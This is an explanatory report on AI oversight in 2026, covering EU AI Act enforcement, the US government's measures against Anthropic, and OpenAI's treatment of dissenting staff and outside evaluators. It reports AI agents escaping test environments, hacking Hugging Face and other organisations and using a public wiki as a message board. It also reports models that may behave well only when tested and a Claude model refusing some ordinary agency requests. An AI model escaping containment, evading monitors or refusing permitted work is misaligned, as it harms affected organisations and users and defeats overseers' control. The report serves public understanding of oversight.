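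A study in the journal Mobilization separated two steps that accounts of protest often treat as one. The first is getting members of a pillar, meaning an institution that supports the government, to withdraw that support. Activists did this most effectively through quiet diplomacy and building relationships. The second is what those people do after changing sides. Noncooperation, which means refusing to do the work or provide the support that the government depends on, was particularly successful. Public protest by pillars had less impact.

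The difference is plausible because a civil servant or business leader who hears a private argument can change position without appearing to surrender to a crowd. Once such people have changed sides, refusing to work puts more pressure on the government than adding another public statement to many, because the government may not be able to replace their work. The study illustrates this process with Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution.

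Civil resistance in general was associated with the survival of democracy, but it succeeded less often than campaigns against autocracies do. The study does not show whether the resistance caused the survival. Activists may find it easiest to build quiet relationships with organisations that already doubt the government, which would make the outreach look more effective than it was. Private conversations are also harder to trace than demonstrations, and those that achieved nothing are probably the hardest to trace, which would also exaggerate the effectiveness of outreach. The claim in the journal's newsletter that campaigns can protect democracy "only if" they win over key actors through quiet outreach is too strong.

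The study's sponsors also had an interest in the subject. The Horizons Project conceived and supported the study, and the Democracy Fund gave money. The codebook and data have been deposited, so other researchers can check how each action was classified.

Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* draws on Pinckney and Trilling's research to put the probability of stopping democratic backsliding at about 7.5 per cent where people relied entirely on elections, lawsuits and legislation, without a civil resistance movement. This is not the success rate of a lawsuit or an election campaign, because countries where nobody organises protests or boycotts may already have weaker oppositions, more frightened populations, or courts and legislatures under the government's control.

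## National blocks on ChatGPT and Grok, and the EU's powers over AI models

In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, and OpenAI made changes so it could return. In January 2026 several countries blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexualised images of real people. Since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to fine AI developers, demand documents from them and test their models, which could help outsiders learn more about what happens inside the companies.

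### What a block can change

Regulators could object to Grok's pictures without seeing xAI's records, and they could test a remedy by asking the chatbot for another picture. But such a test can miss differently worded requests that still produce these pictures, and it cannot show when managers learned of the problem or what they decided to do about it.

A data-protection authority has a harder job, because companies handle personal data mostly out of sight. Users can see a new privacy notice or setting, but not what the company does with their conversations. A country that lifts a block once the product has changed gets a change of conduct, but it gets access to the company only if it also asked for that.

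In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened a formal investigation of X, the social network where the Grok images had appeared. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the material included possible child sexual abuse images. The EU also passed a law that, from 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse images or non-consensual sexually explicit content. The ban covers every developer, whereas a block on Grok affects only Grok.

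### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026. They apply wherever a company has its headquarters (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) lists the enforcement powers by article.

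| Article | Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Information | Require documents and other evidence that a company complies |
| 92 | Evaluation | Test a model, or have others test it, and require access for this |
| 93 | Measures | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fines | Impose up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

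A company can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers or for refusing access to a model, even if it has not released a dangerous model. This helps a regulator facing a closed institution, because the regulator can punish concealment before it knows what the company concealed.

Before ordering measures, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. This gives the company some hope that yielding will end the matter. But because the Commission has to judge whether each company's commitments are good enough, the assurance is weaker than in the American law on Chinese audits, which reset its count once inspectors had complete access.

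The AI Office may also be able to inspect a company's premises and interview people when it investigates AI systems under its exclusive supervision, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These include systems that a company builds on its own model, which would appear to cover ChatGPT. For the models themselves, the article describes requests for documents and evaluations. Evaluations show what a model can do, but investigators need a company's records and staff to find out why it missed a warning.

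The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. An employee or a customer could use these to tell the office which records to ask for.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its powers within a month, by sending AI providers requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is more likely to have seen the letters. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed the requests the week they went out, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

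Some of the requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system, but it risks a fine if it answers and misleads the regulator. Ignoring a request about a general-purpose model can also lead to a fine, according to the same article, so answering these letters does not seem to have been optional.

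Two sets of incidents made the security questions urgent. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late August | The AI Office sends its first requests |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI has filed an incident report about agents that used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board |
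| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency has access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and is testing both |
| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson says the EU can restrict, withdraw or recall models |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives their replies |
| Early December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings |

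At first, the Commission would not name the recipients and said only that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which describes that report, both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. Because the AI Office can compel answers, it does not have to rely on what companies volunteer.

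In Lisbon on 9 November, Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that her staff were studying the replies. But the Commission still lacked a full picture of the incidents and had learned of some from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission was now asking how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices.

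She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a fine for incomplete answers will not fully solve the problem, because a company can hand over every incident report it holds and still leave out incidents it never noticed. To find those, an outsider would have to examine, and preferably test, the systems that record what agents do.

Late reporting is another difficulty. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". KIberblick cites a report that OpenAI's leaders knew about the Graz wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when OpenAI's incident report arrived, so outsiders could not tell whether it was late. A regulator that keeps such details private may learn a lot about a company without making it much more open to anyone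 else.

The Commission had not yet opened formal proceedings, although several news outlets called the October exchange an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, relying on unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. Around the same time, KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* noted that neither company had received a penalty.

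By then the EU had obtained documents, answers and access to two advanced models for testing, though the companies still controlled the search for the records they sent. It is too early to credit the EU with changing the companies' conduct. Both had their own reasons to tighten security after their models attacked other organisations, and the Commission had asked about the changes they had made but had not ordered any.

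### Models that have not gone on sale

The incidents happened during testing, and the AI Act exempts some research. Lawyers who dispute the Commission's authority argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. If they are right, the EU cannot inspect the experiments a company runs to develop those models.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who gave reporters a different reading. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

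On this reading, the Commission's authority begins when containment fails, so it could not ask why a model escaped until the damage was done. A near miss that stayed inside the company might never trigger that authority, even if it revealed the same weakness.

The Commission could also rely on Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is more useful to anyone who wants oversight before release, because the duty would already have applied when the company set up the test. But it is harder to reconcile with an official's promise not to apply the rules during testing. Courts may have to settle the question, and until then companies have some reason to contest demands about unreleased models.

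### How much a fine could cost

The €15 million figure matters only for smaller developers. Three per cent of turnover exceeds it once a company's turnover passes €500 million, so for a large developer

maximum fine = 0.03 × worldwide annual turnover

which is about eleven days' turnover.

Press reports of an AI company's revenue often give a run rate instead, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, the run rate can be far higher than its turnover. Suppose a developer's monthly revenue rises steadily from $2 billion in January to $6 billion in December.

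| | Annual figure | 3 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| December run rate | $72 billion | $2.16 billion |
| Turnover for the year | $48 billion | $1.44 billion |

Using the run rate would overstate the maximum fine by 50%. By December, the company would bring in enough revenue to cover the correct maximum in about a week.

A fine of that size would still hurt a company that spends more than it earns, which would have to find the money elsewhere. But a developer might accept the fine to keep a damaging record secret, because the value of secrecy, V in the inequality (p − q)S > V, can exceed the largest fine. The power to restrict or recall a model matters more here, because a company could lose its European sales for as long as it held out. Regnier publicly mentioned recalls, but only for "extreme cases", and the Commission has not yet shown that it would order one.

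### Meta turns down a test

On 24 November 2026, Meta launched Muse in Britain. Muse is an AI agent that can shop, book travel and send emails for its user. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial services, had proposed a joint test of Muse in its sandbox, a controlled environment for trying out new products. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said Meta had declined.

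The FCA wanted to see how Muse behaved with ordinary consumers, according to Realtid's *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*. The FCA was particularly concerned about payments, and about users who might not realise what their instructions would lead to. Payne said such a test normally took weeks or months to plan, and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta would therefore probably have had to delay the launch.

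Meta said in an emailed statement, reported in CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*, "We’ve engaged constructively with the appropriate regulatory authorities and will continue to do so." In the statement, Meta neither disputed Payne's account nor explained the refusal.

Meta had no evident duty to take part. According to the FCA's *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely*, companies apply to join its testing schemes. The first firms in its live-testing programme included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Banks need the FCA's permission to operate, so they have good reason to cooperate. Anthropic also supports the sandbox, but the FCA describes it as supplying its Claude models to participating firms, which is different from submitting its own product for testing.

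A sandbox trial shortly before the Muse launch shows what the FCA might have learned. An AI agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's, paying from a customer's Lloyds Bank account without a card. The customer's mandate capped each payment and the monthly total, and the agent never received the account's security details. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) notes that Muse pays with an ordinary bank card, which has no such built-in limits, although Meta says users must approve each purchase.

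Other British requests to Meta went better.

| Request | Law behind it | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| FCA: test Muse jointly before launch | None that required a test | Declined |
| FCA: obtain permission for any regulated financial service | Financial regulation | Launched without access to users' bank data |
| Competition and Markets Authority: make the terms fairer | Consumer protection law | Changed the terms |
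| Information Commissioner's Office: let users understand and control the use of their data | Data protection law | Agreed to a voluntary reporting scheme |

The item in the second row changed the product most. The American version of Muse can use a customer's bank balances, investments and mortgage details to give personal financial guidance, but the British version cannot (Seers, *UK financial watchdog delivers AI warning as Meta launches adapted Muse*). Meta told Reuters that it would connect Muse to banks in Britain only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needed. The FCA could not make Meta take a test, but Meta had reason to keep regulated services out of the first British version.

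The reporting scheme is a partial exception, since Meta agreed to it without an order. Paul Arnold, the head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it would let his staff "scrutinise" the technology (LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*). But reporting after launch burdens a company less than postponing the launch, and the ICO could use data protection law if Meta refused. Meta also presumably chooses much of what it reports, whereas the FCA could have observed Muse's failures directly in a joint test.

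In the week before Meta launched its AI agent Muse in Britain, Reuters reported that the company's own staff had complained about the agent, and that in one case it had sent a message containing random bank balances. Most of the problems came from a bug that had since been fixed, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners*. Outsiders learned of the problems from a news agency, much as the Commission learned of some agent incidents.

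### When a developer threatens to leave

A company can use market access as leverage against a government by threatening to withdraw its product. Short of leaving, it can delay a launch or hold back a feature, as Meta did with bank connections in Britain, and let customers complain to their own government about what they are missing.

A company's threat to leave the EU is believable only if leaving would cost it less than staying. Leaving costs the company its profit on EU sales every year, while a single fine is at most 3 per cent of turnover. If the EU provides 20 per cent of turnover at a 30 per cent margin, leaving costs 6 per cent of turnover a year, twice the largest fine. If it provides 10 per cent at a 20 per cent margin, leaving costs only 2 per cent. Compliance has its own costs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer with a large and profitable European business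 would rather pay one fine than leave. A developer still losing money on each European customer could leave more cheaply, at least in the short term.

Customers can also weaken a developer's threat to leave the EU by arranging a second supplier. KIberblick advises project managers to consider doing so and to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk, noting that American government orders had cut off two Anthropic models in June. The more customers follow this advice, the less any one company's departure would hurt them, and the more certain they would be to switch to a competitor. A threat by several large developers to leave together would be much stronger.

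American companies may also get help from Washington. President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. In November, however, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that European civil society organisations were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act, which suggests they were unsure of that support.

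If a developer left the EU market, the EU would lose much of its power to obtain the company's records, just as American audit inspectors lose much of theirs when a Chinese company leaves the American exchanges. Leaving would also do little to protect Europeans from the developer's AI, since an agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a European server even if its developer sells nothing in Europe.

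## The US government's measures against Anthropic in 2026

The European Commission used its power over the market to question AI companies about their safety practices. The US government used similar power against one of them, Anthropic, twice in 2026. In February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models, and cut the company off when it refused. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models. Anthropic fought the first measure in court and complied with the second within days.

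### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

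Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the contract's terms. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. The department was also a closed institution in this dispute, and Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each limit. American law lets the government buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought this incompatible with democracy even where it was legal. He accepted that the country might come to need fully autonomous weapons, but objected to them mainly because, he said, today's models were not reliable enough to control them.

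Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, objected to a supplier having a veto over lawful military operations. His department also feared that Anthropic's limits would interfere at a critical moment. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix that problem, but if Claude refused a request in the middle of a battle, people could die before anyone corrected it.

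### A three-day ultimatum

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Each threat could still have been believable, because Hegseth needed to carry out only one. On the 26th Amodei publicly refused and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

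At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including purely civilian business. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) pointed out that such a ban could kill any company that relied on Amazon for cloud storage and Nvidia for chips.

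The $200 million agreement was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose. More than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. It feared losing at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. These are Anthropic's own estimates as the plaintiff, and a court order in March prevented the full loss.

The government's later behaviour is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it.

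### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
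| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the measures for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force during the case |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The wording of the laws explains much of the split. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court did not dispute that the first law required a bad motive or that Anthropic had none, but it held that the second law required no such motive. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the majority found a risk in the way Anthropic trained Claude, since training could limit how the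 military could use the model even if Anthropic never modified it again.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the second law also required malice. The majority's reading seems to cover almost any supplier that can restrict how its product works. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics contractor would count as a risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

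The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The timing fits either explanation, because Anthropic rejected the contract term and criticised the department in the same statement. The department's own documents support the California court's view. Michael's four-page memo, which contains the government's whole rationale, says the risk grew partly because Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". That makes it hard to accept the appeals court's finding of "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements. But Hegseth had made the designation conditional on the contract term before Amodei published his refusal, so the contract dispute was probably also a reason.

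The California ruling permanently blocks the first designation and the ban on unrelated business, but does not require the department to buy from Anthropic. The second designation remains in force. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, defence contractors may still have to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products on covered work, or remove them.

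On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, and courts rarely grant such requests, but the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve Anthropic's chances.

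### OpenAI's replacement deal

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI revealed its own agreement with the department. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it preserved the limits Anthropic had fought for. According to Armstrong's *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?*, the agreement did this by referring to existing law instead of writing explicit prohibitions. This difference matters most for surveillance. If the law allows the government to buy Americans' location records and analyse them with AI, a clause that forbids only illegal surveillance does not prevent it. Amodei, who runs a competing company, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked in March.

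The deal was unpopular. Within a week, Chatham House reported that Altman had conceded it looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and had sought to amend it. More than 300 Google employees and 60 at OpenAI signed letters urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's store. Armstrong doubted that this would help Anthropic much with businesses, because even sympathetic customers risked losing Pentagon work if they used Claude.

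Rival suppliers made the threat easier for the department to carry out. Elon Musk's xAI had also agreed to provide Grok for classified systems without company-imposed restrictions. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept them, do without the best models, or try to compel a company to supply it. Anthropic kept its limits, but the department found other suppliers willing to work on its terms.

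### The June export order

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, then ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says he threatened criminal and civil penalties. He relied on laws that let the government restrict exports of civilian technology if an adversary's military could use it for intelligence.

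Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June. The order applied to people based on their nationality, so blocking access from foreign countries would not have been enough. A French engineer working in Texas would have counted as a foreign national, and a company that sells to the public rarely knows its users' citizenship. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

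### Why Anthropic fought one measure and obeyed the other

| | Defense Department, February | Commerce Department, June |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Allow every lawful military use | Stop foreign access to two models without a licence |
| Duty to comply | None, because a supplier can decline a contract | Legal duty under export controls |
| Threatened penalty | Loss of government and defence-related business | Criminal and civil penalties |
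| Time allowed | Months of talks, then three days | Immediate |
| Main cost of complying | Giving up limits the company called essential | Lost sales of two new models |
| Response | Refused, then sued | Suspended access |

Legal force probably explains most of the difference. Anthropic broke no law by turning down a contract, and Hegseth said he had many other vendors. Defying the export order would have exposed the company to prosecution even if a court later found the order invalid.

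A lawsuit would also have been too slow to help much. In March, Anthropic waited 17 days for its first court order against the Pentagon's measures. The export restrictions lasted 18 days, so a court acting at the same speed in June would have lifted them only about a day early.

What Anthropic stood to give up, V in the inequality (p − q)S > V, was also much greater in February than in June. Anthropic told the California court that dropping its limits would erode its founding purpose. The June order was to withhold a product, and the company already favoured some restrictions of that kind. Amodei had called for strong export controls on chips, and said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

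Complying might also have protected Anthropic less than Hegseth's threat implied. His lawyers later told the California court that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. The court took this as conceding that accepting the terms in February would not have spared the company. If so, q, the chance of punishment despite compliance, was high. But Anthropic could not have known that at the time, and Hegseth had told it that accepting would avert the designation.

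It is less clear whether complying in June got the order lifted. CNA reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the order but gives no reason. Something Anthropic did may have satisfied officials, or they may have decided the order was too broad.

### Who directs the pressure

In February the government used its economic power to try to remove a safeguard, and in June the same administration used that power to restrict models that could help foreign hackers. Both times it threatened to take away Anthropic's customers. People who want governments to have more power over AI developers therefore cannot assume that governments will use it to make AI safer.

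Amodei and the department also disagree about whether the two limits are safeguards. Both claimed to be protecting American troops. Amodei saw the limits as protecting civilians and soldiers from an unreliable system, while the department saw them as a danger because a supplier's scruples might interrupt an operation.

The American law on Chinese audits made this problem less likely. Congress set the condition for relief, and a separate board tested whether China had met it. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth made the demand, decided that Anthropic was a risk and chose the penalty. The second law required his department to follow certain procedures before acting, but the appeals court treated the department's failure to follow them as harmless.

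The government's supporters argue that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. If every supplier wrote its own rules, commanders might have to check an operation against several companies' terms of service. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential technology keeping control over lawful uses. Amodei agrees that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

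This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which nobody disputes the department may do, but it does much less to justify Hegseth's attempt to stop a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work. It also leaves open which elected officials should decide. Hegseth required "any lawful use" terms in his own January memo, and Congress had not voted on whether AI should analyse purchased records of Americans' movements. Amodei's case for the surveillance limit rests on that gap in the law. Chatham House argues more broadly that contract negotiations are settling questions that belong in legislatures and treaties. A company's refusal can delay a harmful use while Congress decides, but it is a poor substitute for a law because the next supplier can agree to the terms.

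The designation may also make developers less open with the government. Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution told GZERO Media (2026) that companies might become more cautious about working with officials who could ruin them over a misstep. Anthropic briefed several government agencies on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and a developer that fears punishment has less reason to offer such briefings.

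### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill that would let only a court suspend an AI model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, which relays reporting by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model. The judge could do so only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

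Evaluators from a Commerce Department registry could examine the developers. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department.

The bill would forbid any other agency or official to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This ban might have prevented the June order, if a court regarded an export restriction as a suspension. It would probably not have prevented the Pentagon's designation, because the Pentagon told customers not to buy from Anthropic but left the company free to run its models.

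The most obvious objections are that Anthropic drafted a law that would regulate Anthropic itself, and that the law's thresholds are high. A model that helped criminals steal $900 million without injuring anyone would fall below them. So would a serious danger that was still months away, because the threat has to be imminent. The company also has a financial interest in predictable rules because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and Democrats have resisted such overrides in earlier proposals. Paying evaluators the same fee whatever they find would remove the most direct incentive to please a developer, but an evaluator might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

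Several rival proposals would give officials more power. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order a shutdown when a model endangers lives or the economy. According to CNA, Anthropic told California's governor in October that it opposed requiring developers to build switches to shut down a whole model. It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one AI agent or cutting off one customer.

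In September a bipartisan group of senators discussed letting the government block a model first, after which the company could challenge the decision in court. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge ruled against it. Anthropic's approach would protect a developer from a politically motivated order, but it would leave the public exposed to a dangerous model while officials prepared their case. Judges can act within hours in an emergency if they have the evidence, but the developer would hold much of it.

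## OpenAI, its dissenting staff and its outside evaluators

Outsiders can learn what an AI developer knows about its own models if its staff tell them or if the company lets them examine the models. OpenAI has restricted both. In 2024 it dropped contract terms that had kept former employees quiet, but in October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. In November it signed agreements with four groups of outside evaluators, on more restrictive terms than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

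### The exit agreements of 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted. Stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can be worth more than a salary at a fast-growing company. Someone with options worth $1 million would have had to risk losing them to criticise OpenAI after leaving.

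Journalists exposed the terms that month, and OpenAI removed them. The close timing suggests that the publicity caused the change. Altman later said he wanted employees to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

Former employees could now speak more freely, but outsiders still could not check what they said. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise to spend at least 20 per cent of its computing power on safety. Altman repeated the promise, but nobody outside the company could inspect its computing records to see whether OpenAI had kept it.

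OpenAI also continued to treat internal information as secret. In April 2024 it had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Testing from outside

OpenAI has let outside groups test its models before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies about safety, that evaluators had received both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems.

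Such tests become less reliable as models improve. Apollo Research (2026), a group that studies whether models deceive their developers, warns that a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only during the test. It wants evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Separately, it argues for outside reviews of training, in which a reviewer could read a developer's sensitive records and publish only the conclusion. This would make the developer's claims more credible without exposing its secrets. Apollo's argument about testing is sound, though the group would gain work from the reviews it proposes.

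METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had wanted more dependable access for years. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots without formal access commitments. Outside access grew before the summer's incidents, and by February 2026 both companies, along with Google and Meta, were taking part in a larger pilot on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had not removed anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

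### Six days at OpenAI

After its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate at its offices. According to Mother Jones, they had only two days at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six.

The three could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. Six days was also too short to establish how typical the breach was. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

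### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, and Korbak was on the safety team.

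The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays the Journal's reporting, describes the investigation. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, a model whose design was said to improve performance but make its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI's security team asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Greenblatt, partly through disappearing messages.

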